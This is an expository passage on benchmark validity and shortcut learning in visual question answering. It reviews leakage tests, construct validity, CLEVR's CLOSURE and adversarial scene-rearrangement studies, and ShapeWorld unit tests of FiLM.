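Similar faults appear in newer tests. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines datasets that test whether a model can recognise unanswerable questions. In a subset of one dataset, a classifier that saw only the text separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly. The designers had made the unanswerable ones by removing answer options or using standard phrases. In a subset of another, a classifier that saw only the images also separated them perfectly, because masking part of a picture had left visible traces.

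The usual check for such leaks is to give a model the questions without the images. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, show that this check can miss patterns that the model has not yet learned. They trained a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's test questions and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had scored every question. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a template-based test of spatial understanding in videos, the model scored 25.5% before this training and 39.1% after it. On MMStar, whose designers had selected questions that require the image, it started at 24.2% and gained only 5.4 points. One pattern a model could learn from VSI-Bench is that more than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2".

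Models can pick up these patterns from training data made with the same templates, even without seeing the test. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 such questions, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning. Brown and colleagues also released a corrected version of the benchmark, which leaves out 54% of the questions. On this version, the fine-tuned model scored 32.0% without the video, down from 44.7%, and 48.7% with it, down from 57.1%.

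### Is a shortcut a mistake?

One reply to the critique is that a rule is not an error if it works on the data it was meant for. For example, a system that identifies sports in ordinary photographs may do well to rely on rackets. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) partly supports this view. It fine-tuned two vision-language models on data with an increasing share of examples in which a familiar association misleads. The models improved on new kinds of misleading examples but became less accurate on ordinary ones.

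The reply is sound as long as nobody claims the network has a wider ability. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token in the scans, and could combine this with that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Its score was a fair measure of accuracy at the original hospitals but poor evidence that it could recognise the disease.

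A more difficult objection is that a model can only fail to learn the intended rule if someone has specified that rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no common formal definition of a shortcut feature. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see why researchers call a correlation "spurious". Papers called it spurious because it would not generalise (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was unlike what a person would use (18%), and some gave more than one reason. Researchers who appealed to generalisation rarely said which data a rule should generalise to. They need to, because no rule works on all possible data.

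CLEVR has an advantage over most datasets because its geometric definition of "left of" applies to any new scene. Even so, a model could learn that rule perfectly and still misunderstand some ordinary uses of "left".

People use shortcuts too, as defenders of the models can point out. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". A simple rule based on one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs. Among participants who saw all the bugs in mixed order, 47.6% were following only this rule by the third of five training blocks, and 30.2% still did so in the final test, despite feedback after every training trial. Of the small neural networks that saw the same sequences, 39.7% ended with the simple rule. Shortcuts therefore look like a common result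 of learning. That doesn't make a score better evidence of ability, but it does mean that a fair comparison must test people for shortcuts too.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, made such a comparison on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. OpenAI's o3, which received the grids as numbers, solved 75.6% of the puzzles, against 73% for people, who saw pictures. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each solution. About 27% of o3's correct solutions came with a rule that was wrong or unintended, compared with about 7% of people's, though the researchers could not classify another 19% or so of the people's rules. In one puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, got the right answer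 by chance when it sorted the code numbers of the rarest colours and chose the second smallest.

That rule is bad because it depends on arbitrary code numbers. A rule isn't bad just because a person would use a different one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model lacks an ability because its method differs from ours. They argue that a network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if people do it differently.

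A model may also have an ability but fail a test of it for an unrelated reason. When o3 received ConceptARC puzzles as images, it produced the correct grid for only 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Accuracy may therefore underestimate what a model has learned, as well as overestimate it.

### Construct validity

Psychologists cannot measure intelligence or personality directly, so they ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this idea to machine learning by listing the assumptions behind each conclusion from a score. To infer how a model will do on new items from the same source, researchers need a large enough random sample that is independent of the model. To infer how it will do on other datasets for the same task, they need evidence that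 performance is stable across them. To draw a conclusion about the task in general, they also need an argument that the dataset covers its essential parts.

Scores on one dataset can be a better guide to which model is best than to how accurate it will be on new data. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers recreated ImageNet using the original collection method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept the same ranking. Rankings on CLEVR were less stable, as NS-VQA's fall from first place in CoGenT shows.

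Researchers often check construct validity by comparing several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and that the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Researchers can't check either with a single total score. Boglioni and colleagues compared language test sets that were all meant to measure the same task, and the sets did not agree, which is a reason to be cautious about treating any one of them as the measure of that task.

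Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues advise designers to define the ability precisely and, if it has several parts, to measure each one separately. CLEVR's question types partly do this, but a counting question can also require a model to recognise objects and combine properties.

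## Do models that solve CLEVR cope when its questions or scenes are rearranged?

Someone who understands the phrase "the same size as the cube" can usually understand it in any question where it makes sense. CLEVR's templates use such phrases in only a few kinds of question, so a high CLEVR score doesn't show whether a model can do the same. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) tested this in *CLOSURE* by moving the phrases into other kinds of question about ordinary CLEVR images. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) kept the questions and moved the objects instead. Neither group introduced words, shapes or colours that were not in the models' training data. Most of their results are for models published between 2017 and 2021.

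### Familiar phrases in new questions

CLEVR's questions often identify an object by its relation to another one. A spatial phrase gives the object's position relative to the other, as in "the ball behind the cube", and a matching phrase gives a property that the two share, as in "the ball that is the same size as the cube". Spatial phrases appear almost everywhere in CLEVR. They can contain other spatial phrases, combine through "and" or "or", and identify the objects in a comparison, while matching phrases never do any of these.

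Bahdanau and colleagues replaced a spatial phrase with a matching one in seven kinds of question where the result read naturally and CLEVR's generator could never have produced it. In the names of the seven tests, "mat" stands for a matching phrase and "spa" for a spatial one:

- embed_spa_mat has a spatial phrase inside a matching one: "Is there a ball that is the same colour as the cube behind the cylinder?"
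- embed_mat_spa has a matching phrase inside a spatial one: "Is there a ball behind the cube that is the same colour as the cylinder?"
- compare_mat uses a matching phrase in a comparison: "There is another ball that is the same size as the red cube; is it the same colour as the cylinder?"
- compare_mat_spa is similar, but identifies the last object by its position.
- or_mat asks for a count: "How many things are balls or cubes that are the same size as the cylinder?"
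- or_mat_spa is similar, but the balls must also be in a certain position.
- and_mat_spa joins the two kinds of phrase: "What colour is the thing that is behind the ball and is the same size as the cube?"

Each test has 3,600 questions. These could be harder than the average CLEVR question simply because they are long, so Bahdanau and colleagues compared each test with the most similar questions that CLEVR's templates allow. For or_mat, the comparison questions include "How many things are balls or cubes behind the cylinder?" In both sets of counting questions, the answers 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, so a model that guesses among them scores about 33%. CLEVR's check for degenerate questions had covered only spatial phrases, and the researchers extended it to matching phrases.

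Some of the questions are ambiguous in English. In the or_mat example, a reader might think the balls must also match the cylinder's size. The intended reading applies the phrase only to the nearest noun, as CLEVR's own questions do. Since the models did well on the matched CLEVR questions, they had evidently learned this convention for spatial phrases.

### Accuracy on the seven tests

The table gives average accuracy on four of the tests, in per cent, with the standard deviation over five or ten training runs. The figure in brackets is the same model's accuracy on the matched CLEVR questions. The last three rows are neural module networks, which build a new network for each question out of small trained modules, one for each step of the question's program. Tensor-NMN appeared as "program generator" in the earlier table of CLEVR scores, and Vector-NMN is a new design by Bahdanau and colleagues.

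| Model | embed_mat_spa | compare_mat | or_mat | and_mat_spa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 62.0 ± 11 (98.5) | 66.2 ± 8.5 (98.9) | 34.4 ± 11 (91.0) | 41.4 ± 18 (96.1) |
| MAC | 76.8 ± 11 (98.8) | 65.3 ± 8.6 (99.2) | 75.2 ± 13 (95.3) | 63.7 ± 25 (98.9) |
| NS-VQA | 97.3 ± 4.6 (100) | 96.1 ± 6.2 (100) | 69.5 ± 28 (100) | 33.3 ± 18 (100) |
| Vector-NMN, own programs | 97.3 ± 2.4 (98.5) | 95.3 ± 5.7 (99.4) | 64.9 ± 25 (92.7) | 32.5 ± 17 (98.1) |
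| Tensor-NMN, true programs | 79.3 ± 0.8 (98.3) | 90.7 ± 1.8 (99.2) | 44.8 ± 6.8 (94.4) | 64.9 ± 2.0 (99.0) |
| Vector-NMN, true programs | 98.7 ± 0.2 (98.5) | 98.5 ± 0.2 (99.4) | 91.5 ± 0.8 (92.7) | 86.3 ± 2.5 (98.1) |

Every model did well on embed_spa_mat, where even FiLM scored 93.4%, but most lost accuracy on most of the other tests. FiLM scored 34.4% on or_mat, which is close to chance, although it answered 91% of the matched questions correctly. It could count objects that fitted either of two descriptions, and it had learned to use matching phrases from CLEVR, but it could not combine the two skills in one question.

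NS-VQA's failures are easier to locate. Its hand-written code can run any valid program, and its perfect score on the matched questions suggests that the model recognised the objects. So the errors must come mainly from the network that translates questions into programs, which Bahdanau and colleagues had trained on the programs of all 700,000 CLEVR training questions.

The large standard deviations mean that training runs with the same design and data gave very different results on the new questions. All the NS-VQA runs scored 100% on CLEVR, but their accuracy on or_mat had a standard deviation of 28 points. Results also depended on the software. MAC scored 75.2% on or_mat with the reimplementation used for the table, but 57.8% with the original code.

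### Why the modules did not recombine

The low scores of Tensor-NMN are surprising because its inventors meant its modules to work in any combination. The model had the correct program for every question in these tests, so errors in translating questions into programs can't explain the result. A module for "same size" that worked in one program did not work properly in another.

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the connection between modules caused the problem. In Tensor-NMN, each module passes on a full grid of feature maps, which can hold a lot of information about every part of the image. Because the modules train together, one module can come to depend on details in the output of the modules that usually precede it. Those details may be missing or mean something else when a different module precedes it.

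Vector-NMN therefore has a narrower connection between modules. Each module processes the image anew, and the outputs of earlier modules adjust its processing through scales and shifts, as the question does in FiLM. The module then passes on only the highest value of each feature map. Given the true programs, Vector-NMN came within about a point of its accuracy on the matched questions on every test except and_mat_spa.

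Vector-NMN differs from the older design in several ways, so Bahdanau and colleagues also tested two intermediate versions. One gave every module access to the image. The other also shared most of the weights between modules, as Vector-NMN does, but still passed on full grids. Both were less accurate on the rearranged questions than on the matched ones, which suggests that reducing the grid to a list was the important change. The evidence is slightly weaker for the version with shared weights, because it was also less accurate on CLEVR, at 94.8%.

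An earlier study by some of the same researchers reached a different conclusion about Tensor-NMN. It used a simpler dataset, SQOOP, with questions such as whether one object is to the left of another, and kept most pairs of objects out of training. Tensor-NMN answered questions about the new pairs perfectly when its modules were arranged in a tree. Bahdanau and colleagues could not explain why the results differed. Someone who had read only the SQOOP study might have concluded that modular networks had solved systematic generalization.

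### Repair with 36 examples

Bahdanau and colleagues next gave three of the models 36 examples from each test, 252 in all. They repeated each example 300 times, mixed the copies with the CLEVR training data and continued training the models.

When the examples came with their programs, NS-VQA scored 100% on all seven tests. On six of the tests, Vector-NMN came within about a point of its own accuracy on the matched questions. On the seventh, and_mat_spa, it reached only 87.8%, about what it had scored when given the true programs before the extra training, so the remaining fault was in its modules and not in the translation of questions into programs.

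Without the programs, these two models had to find them by generating programs and reinforcing those that gave the right answer. This worked on six tests and failed on and_mat_spa, where NS-VQA reached 51.2% and Vector-NMN 40.8%. The translator gave the right programs such a low probability that it never generated them.

MAC uses no programs and learned directly from the answers. It rose to 93.0% on and_mat_spa, far above the other two without programs, and to 91.3% on or_mat. But it reached only 80.7% on compare_mat, with a standard deviation still at 18 points, compared with 99.2% on the matched questions. Gaps of 3 to 19 points remained on every test except embed_spa_mat, which it had handled from the start.

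### A missing ability or a missing example?

The models may have lacked examples rather than an ability. Nothing in CLEVR's training data shows that a matching phrase may follow "or", and 36 examples were enough to correct NS-VQA. Johnson and colleagues had made a similar point about CoGenT's swapped colours.

This defence is only partly right. Vector-NMN was trained on the same CLEVR data as Tensor-NMN and, given the true programs, answered 91.5% of the or_mat questions correctly without any new examples. The data therefore contained enough for a suitable network to learn steps that it could recombine, so whether an example is "missing" depends on the architecture.

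The repair is also limited evidence of generalization, because the or_mat combination is no longer new to a model that has trained on 36 such questions. Bahdanau and colleagues trained on all seven kinds at once, so we can't tell from their results whether the models learned a general rule for matching phrases or learned each kind separately. Training on six kinds and testing on the seventh would help distinguish these possibilities.

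Recent work on text models explains why such tests can give conflicting results. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters, such as sorting it and then keeping only the vowels. They tested the models on new sequences of the same functions. In one set of functions, no two sequences gave the same overall result, and models trained only on final answers scored 0% on new sequences, even those with two steps.

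Another set contained different sequences that often gave the same result. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had such an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did. So a model can succeed on a combination that looks new because it has already learned the same overall function in another form. CLEVR's effective questions are a related problem, since a model can often answer a long question by answering a shorter one. CLOSURE's check for degenerate questions removes some of these cases, but not all.

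Pruthi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell steadily as functions in the test moved to positions they had seldom occupied in training, even in models that had learned to write out each intermediate result. Their experiments used simple sequences of functions, not images, but CLOSURE's questions are an extreme case of the same kind of change, because they contain matching phrases in places where those phrases never appeared in training.

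CLOSURE is good evidence that the trained models had not learned what matching phrases mean independently of the surrounding question. It is weaker evidence about what the architectures could learn, because a small change to the training data made a large difference.

### Moving the objects

Mouselinos and colleagues set up a game between a model trained on CLEVR and a second network, the attacker. The attacker receives a question and a list of the scene's objects with their properties and positions. It can move the objects but can't add, remove or repaint any. It tries to make the model change a correct answer while the true answer stays the same. For example, if the question is whether there is a cube between two balls, the attacker may move the cube anywhere between them.

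The attacker learns from rewards. It gets 1 point for turning a right answer into a wrong one and 0.1 for changing an answer that was already wrong. It loses 0.1 if the answer doesn't change and 0.8 if the new scene is invalid. The attacker has no access to the model's weights, its confidence or even the rendered image, so the same method works on any model that answers questions.

A scene must pass two automatic checks to count as valid. The first runs the question's program on the new positions and rejects the scene if the correct answer has changed. The second applies CLEVR's rules about the number of objects, the distance between them and how much of each must be visible. Without the second check, the attacker spread the objects so far apart that the camera had to zoom out, and large objects looked small.

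Mouselinos and colleagues trained separate attackers on sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 items, with thirty runs for each size. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MDETR is a transformer from 2021 that first learned to match words with objects in 1.3 million captioned images.

| Model | Original CLEVR | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 | Worst set of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation network | 93.2 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 90.5 | 47.0 |
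| FiLM | 96.2 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 93.8 | 48.0 |
| Mascharka and colleagues' modular network | 99.1 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 69.0 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 60.0 |

Before the attack, all four models had correctly answered every question in their worst set of 10. Questions about counting and existence were the most vulnerable.

Accuracy drops less on larger sets because a single attacker must learn to handle more items. FiLM's 93.8% on sets of 1,000 therefore reflects the attacker's limits as well as the model's strength. Another version of the attacker, which saw the image instead of the list of objects, lowered FiLM's accuracy only to 93.6% on sets of 10 and did not lower MDETR's. A better attacker might lower accuracy further than any of these results.

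The attacks are also a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the damaging arrangements are very rare. Mouselinos and colleagues replaced the attacker with a program that moved objects at random, subject to the same checks, for up to 5,000 tries per item. Although they used sets on which the attacker had already succeeded, FiLM's accuracy fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%, and MDETR's stayed at 99.7%.

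How much this matters depends on the claim. The random rearrangements are better evidence of how accurate FiLM will be on new CLEVR scenes, and they support its high score. But a few valid counterexamples, however rare, are enough to refute the claim that FiLM follows the intended rule, because that rule gives the right answer in every valid scene.

### Could the new scenes simply be harder to see?

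An attacker might succeed by making objects hard to recognise, in which case the failures would be little evidence about reasoning. Mouselinos and colleagues checked for this in several ways. A separate object detector found the same objects with the same properties before and after the moves in every pair of scenes they examined. In a small survey with 20 examples, people recognised that the answer had stayed the same in 91% of the cases where the moves had made a model fail, close to the 92.6% that people score on CLEVR in general.

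These checks make poor visibility an unlikely explanation for most of the failures, but they don't show that the models recognized the objects correctly. In the examples the researchers inspected, MDETR had identified all the objects, which suggests that the mistake came later. For FiLM, the researchers could not tell whether the error was in recognition or reasoning.

The researchers also added the attacker's scenes to the training data of a relation network. This made the network only slightly more robust, and slightly less accurate on the original CLEVR. CLOSURE's 36 examples had worked much better, perhaps because each showed the model a general pattern it had never seen. The attacker's scenes contain only ordinary arrangements of familiar objects, and correcting the model on one scene may not help it with the next.

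### How many scenes must a model see?

If a network saw every possible arrangement of objects in training, it could answer every question from memory. Mouselinos and colleagues therefore asked what fraction of the arrangements a model must see before it can handle the rest. They restricted objects to the cells of a seven-by-seven grid, so each object had 49 possible positions. Two objects have 49² = 2,401 arrangements, and three have 49³ = 117,649. With four objects, they kept one in place to limit the computation, so the number was again 117,649.

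For each number of objects, they trained a relation network, FiLM and Mascharka and colleagues' modular network on a random share of the arrangements and tested them on the rest. The questions required one reasoning step, two, or a mixture. They repeated this with ten random selections and averaged the results, since the three networks behaved similarly.

The models needed more training examples as the questions became more varied and complex and, to a lesser extent, as the number of objects rose. A network that had learned a general way to compare positions should need few extra examples when a scene has one more object. These networks apparently relied more on having seen similar arrangements.

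That strategy soon becomes impossible, because ten objects on the same grid would have 49¹⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, arrangements, even without changing their colour, shape or size, while CLEVR has 100,000 images. The models' high accuracy under random rearrangement shows that they generalised far beyond the scenes they had seen, but the attacks show that they did not always do so.

### Newer models trained on CLEVR

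Later models have not all improved on these tests. Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, found that a standard transformer scored 97.4% on CLEVR but averaged 57.4% on the seven CLOSURE tests, about the same as FiLM's 56.9%. MDETR averaged 53.3%. It had coped much better than FiLM when objects were moved, but its robustness to new scenes did not extend to new questions. On and_mat_spa it scored 8.6%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing at random among the eight colours, the hardest kind of answer to guess in that test. It probably often misidentified the kind of answer required.

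Yamada and colleagues did much better with a modular design. Their best network, which builds a tree of small transformers from the question's true program, averaged 95.4%. A standard transformer given the same program averaged only 64.5%, so the program alone was not enough. In a simpler version with twelve modules, accuracy was about 93% when each module always handled the same functions, even if the researchers grouped those functions at random. It fell to 68.4% when they assigned modules by position in the program. A module seems to become reusable when it has to perform the same functions in many different places.

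Models that work from the question alone have made less progress. Jaiswal, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reason Iteratively and Parallelly for Complex Visual Reasoning Scenarios*, introduced a network that carries out several operations at once in each of nine steps. It averaged 75.6% on CLOSURE, compared with 73.8% for MAC. It scored 19 points higher than MAC on and_mat_spa but slightly lower on compare_mat, where it scored 62.2%.

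Accuracy has been easier to improve on new combinations of colour and shape than on new combinations of phrases. When Yamada and colleagues used image features from a detector trained on annotated photographs, their standard transformer rose from 78.9% to 87.5% on CoGenT's swapped colours, but only from 57.4% to 62.1% on CLOSURE. Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, also used a pretrained object detector and reached 88.2% on the swapped colours, compared with 99.2% on the familiar ones. Accuracy still depends heavily on the training set. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* tested one model on new combinations in a textured version of CLEVR, and it scored 85.4% after the easiest of three training sets and 55.4% after the hardest. A model given only the questions scored about 41%.

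## What happened when FiLM was trained on one kind of statement at a time?

CLOSURE and the attacks on CLEVR scenes both tested networks trained on CLEVR's full mixture of questions. Kuhnle and colleagues instead trained FiLM separately on several kinds of statement. FiLM learned to count and to judge "more than half" almost perfectly, but it did no better than guessing on most statements that compare objects, although it had scored at least 96% on both of CLEVR's categories of comparison question.

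### How ShapeWorld makes a test item

The statements and pictures came from ShapeWorld, a generator that Kuhnle and Copestake introduced in *SHAPEWORLD* (2017). Its pictures are 64 by 64 pixels and show flat coloured shapes, usually on a black background. Kuhnle describes how the generator produces a picture and a true or false statement about it:

1. It samples a scene. It adds objects one at a time, choosing each one's shape, colour, shade, size, position and rotation at random, and rejects any object that crosses the edge or overlaps another too much. The result is a list of objects, much like CLEVR's scene graph.
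2. It builds a true statement from its meaning. It picks the form of the statement at random, including any number or relation, and then fills in shapes and colours that make the statement true of the scene.
3. If the item is supposed to be false, it alters one detail of the true statement.
4. It renders both parts. It draws the picture from the list, and a general-purpose computer grammar of English turns the meaning into a sentence.

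In Kuhnle's worked example, the scene contains two yellow crosses, a red cross, a yellow pentagon and a red circle. The generator builds the true statement "A circle is a red circle" and changes the colour to get the false statement "A circle is a yellow circle". (The English is stilted, but the networks learn the language from ShapeWorld alone.) The scene contains both a circle and yellow shapes, so a network can reject the false statement only if it connects the colour with the shape.

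The generator picks numbers and relations without using the scene because otherwise a statement's form could give away the answer. For example, scenes are more likely to contain one red square than four, so if the numbers came from the scene, small numbers would tend to go with specific descriptions and large numbers with general ones.

The generator also discards borderline cases. "A square is to the left of a circle" counts as true if some square and some circle satisfy

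*x*(circle) − *x*(square) > max(ε, |*y*(circle) − *y*(square)|),

where ε is a small margin. The circle must therefore be clearly further right, and the horizontal gap must be larger than the vertical one. The statement counts as false only if every square is further right than every circle by more than ε. The generator never uses a scene that falls between these two conditions.

These precautions don't remove every cue. In a later version of ShapeWorld, Kuhnle found that a network given only the statements scored around 60% on most datasets. The training pictures excluded some combinations, such as red squares, but the generator could still produce the words "red square" when it altered a true statement. The network learned to answer "false" whenever a statement mentioned such a combination.

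### Unit tests

Each of Kuhnle's unit tests is a complete generator setting that tests one hypothesis about a model. The researcher starts by assuming that the model lacks the ability being tested, and uses each result to decide what to test next. A model that has the ability should score close to 100%, and Kuhnle doubts that a gain of one to three points could reflect a new ability.

Kuhnle acknowledges that the comparison with software is imperfect, because abilities have no smallest unit. A researcher can narrow a counting test to certain arrangements of objects or widen it to arithmetic. More importantly for the FiLM study, a programmer runs a unit test on a finished program, whereas a ShapeWorld unit test usually includes training data, so each test produces a new network. This is practical because the pictures are small. In Kuhnle's later experiments, 100,000 training iterations took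 most networks two or three hours on ShapeWorld, but 19 to 26 hours on CLEVR's raw images.

Kuhnle also distinguishes evaluating abilities from evaluating applications. To evaluate an application, such as a speech recogniser, researchers should use data from its actual job. Even a small gain may be worth having, and they need to guard against overfitting to one benchmark. To evaluate an ability such as counting, they can use artificial pictures, because counting squares follows the same rules as counting cats. Overfitting is not a danger here in principle, because a network that completely fits a well-designed test has learned the ability. However, its score would not show how well it could estimate the number of people in a crowd.

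Kuhnle thinks researchers who work with photograph datasets such as VQA confuse the two. VQA's designers wanted to test a loosely defined ability to combine vision and language, and paid people to write questions that nobody needed answered. Researchers then treated gains of about a point as if they improved a useful product.

Kuhnle concedes that if a researcher specifies an ability badly, a model may pass an artificial test by using a simpler one. A perfect score on one generator setting is therefore open to the same doubt as a perfect score on CLEVR. *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017) describes success on artificial data as necessary but not sufficient for genuine language understanding. It recommends that researchers avoid relying on a single supposedly representative test set, make test data differ from training data, and run at least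 some experiments on clean data, where hidden cues are less likely.

### The training runs

Kuhnle and colleagues generated a separate dataset for each kind of statement, with 500,000 training items, 10,000 validation items and 10,000 test items. The training and validation pictures generally contained 1 to 4, 6 to 9 or 11 to 14 objects. The test pictures could also contain 5, 10 or 15 objects, and could include any of six held-out combinations of colour and shape, such as red squares and blue circles. Validation accuracy measures performance on items like those in training, while test accuracy also depends on mild systematic generalization. CoGenT is stricter because it withholds more colours for each shape.

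The researchers chose FiLM because it was one of the simplest networks with a near-perfect CLEVR score and did not need functional programs. *CLEVR*'s program-based networks would also have been a poor choice because a program already contains the method of interpretation that the researchers want to discover. *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models* (2018), a follow-up study that also used FiLM, makes this point.

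Every run lasted 100,000 iterations and used FiLM's default hyperparameters. FiLM's standard version for CLEVR uses image features from a network pretrained on photographs. With those features, FiLM reached only 65% to 70% on ShapeWorld's simplest statements, so the researchers instead trained a six-layer convolutional network from scratch as part of each run.

The table gives FiLM's accuracy after training on each dataset alone, in per cent. Chance is 50%.

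| Dataset | Example | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential, one object per picture | "There is a red square." | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Existential | "A red shape is a square." | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Logical | "There is a cyan square or a circle is green." | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Numbers | "At least two shapes are green." | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Quantifiers | "More than half the pentagons are red." | 97.7 | 97.0 |
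| Simple-spatial, two objects per picture | "A square is to the left of a circle." | 85.1 | 61.3 |
| Relational | "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape." | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Implicit-relational | "The left circle is blue." | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Superlatives | "The lowermost yellow shape is a circle." | 50.8 | 50.2 |

The relational dataset also contains comparisons of distance, size, shade, shape and colour. Kuhnle and colleagues trained FiLM on only some of these relations, such as the spatial ones, and it still failed.

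FiLM mastered existential statements within 10,000 iterations and came close to perfect accuracy on logical, number and quantifier statements after about 60,000, so the failure was not a general inability to learn from ShapeWorld. FiLM also did better than the stacked-attention network, which reached 99.1% on number statements, 84.8% on quantifier statements and 76.5% on logical statements.

FiLM's test accuracy on the two existential datasets depended on how many objects each picture contained. Both datasets use the same statements, and FiLM scored 100% in validation on both. On the test set, it scored 99.9% with several objects per picture but only 87.2% with one. Kuhnle and colleagues suggest that the single-object pictures did too little to make FiLM represent shape and colour separately, because it could simply learn each combination it saw. This is harder when other objects in the picture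 share the colour or the shape.

### What 85% on two objects means

Simple-spatial was the only relational dataset on which FiLM made real progress. FiLM's accuracy stayed near 75% for about 50,000 iterations, then climbed to 85.1% and was still rising when training ended. Two simpler networks did almost as well, at 81.4% and 81.9%.

A score of this size does not require comparing positions. Suppose that both objects lie at random positions, that "left of" statements follow the definition above with a negligible ε, and that the generator makes false statements by reversing the direction. A network could then check only which half of the picture the first object is in. Let *g* be the horizontal gap between the objects as a share of the picture's width. Gaps of this size occur with density 2(1 − *g*), and the vertical gap is smaller with probability 2*g* − *g*². The left-hand object lies in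 the left half with probability 1/(2(1 − *g*)) if *g* is below ½, and always does if *g* is larger. Since the vertical gap is the smaller one in half of all scenes, the accuracy is

2 × [∫₀^½ (2*g* − *g*²) d*g* + ∫_½^1 2(1 − *g*)(2*g* − *g*²) d*g*] = 2 × (5/24 + 7/32) = 41/48 ≈ 85.4%.

The same shortcut scored 75% in the earlier example of a square and a circle. It scores higher here because the generator discards many of the narrow gaps on which the shortcut tends to fail.

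Another shortcut is to check whether both objects in the statement are present and ignore the relation. In the first ShapeWorld datasets, a false spatial statement could have a reversed direction, a wrong first object or a wrong second object. If these were equally common, this shortcut would get all the true statements and two-thirds of the false ones right, for an accuracy of 83%.

Both figures are close to FiLM's score, which may be a coincidence. Kuhnle and colleagues report only FiLM's total score for this dataset. A breakdown by type of alteration, or a test with both objects in the same half of the picture, would show whether FiLM had learned to compare positions.

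Such a breakdown had already been useful in the first ShapeWorld paper, where Kuhnle and Copestake tested older networks on spatial statements. One network answered "false" most of the time and had an overall accuracy of 54%. It correctly rejected 98% of the test statements with a reversed direction, but accepted only 41% of the true statements that described the objects fully and 4% of those that used only more general descriptions. Judged on the reversed statements alone, it would have seemed to understand "left" and "right" well.

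### Overlapping shapes

In the first runs, FiLM scored 99.7% on existential statements but only 55.2% on number statements. The generator's default setting allowed shapes to overlap by up to 25% of their area. Reducing this limit to 17.5% made no difference, and reducing it to 10% helped slightly. At 5%, accuracy on number statements rose to about 73%, and without any overlap it reached the 99.6% in the table.

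Someone who tested FiLM only in the default setting might have concluded that it could not count, but would have missed the problem if they had used only pictures without overlap. Kuhnle and colleagues suspect that overlap interferes with learning to recognise objects, because a shape then appears partly against another colour and not just against black. They did not test this explanation, but they found that poor visibility could not be the whole problem. When they added existential statements about overlapping shapes to the training data, FiLM also learned the number statements, even though the shapes still overlapped.

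### Adding easier statements

This result suggested that FiLM may succeed on CLEVR because CLEVR mixes easy and hard questions, and the easy ones help a network learn the hard ones. To test this, Kuhnle and colleagues combined the existential, logical, number and quantifier statements with one of the three datasets on which FiLM had stayed near chance. FiLM then learned the difficult statements too. It also succeeded when they added both the implicit-relational statements and the superlatives, but failed on most other mixtures that contained two or more of the difficult datasets.

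FiLM was then trained on a mixture of just two kinds, relational and simple-spatial statements. When each made up half of the training data, accuracy on the relational statements rose from chance to about 95%. When simple-spatial statements made up 45% or 60% of the data, accuracy on the relational ones stayed at chance. This is hard to explain if the easier, simple-spatial statements help simply by being numerous. FiLM also failed to learn from an even mixture when the relational statements included negated ones.

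These results are good evidence that success on a mixture can be fragile, but weaker evidence that the exact proportion was responsible. Kuhnle and colleagues don't report how results varied across random seeds, and the CLOSURE results showed that training runs with the same data can differ greatly. A run with 50% simple items might fail with another seed, or one with 45% might succeed. The researchers suggest that the make-up of the training data could explain some of the instability usually attributed to seeds and hyperparameters. To separate these causes, they would have needed several runs at each proportion.

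### Training on easier statements first

Kuhnle and colleagues also tried curriculum learning, or training on easier items before harder ones. They took the FiLM network trained on simple-spatial statements and continued training it on the relational dataset. Accuracy rose sharply at first, passed 85% after about 20,000 iterations and reached about 95% after 100,000.

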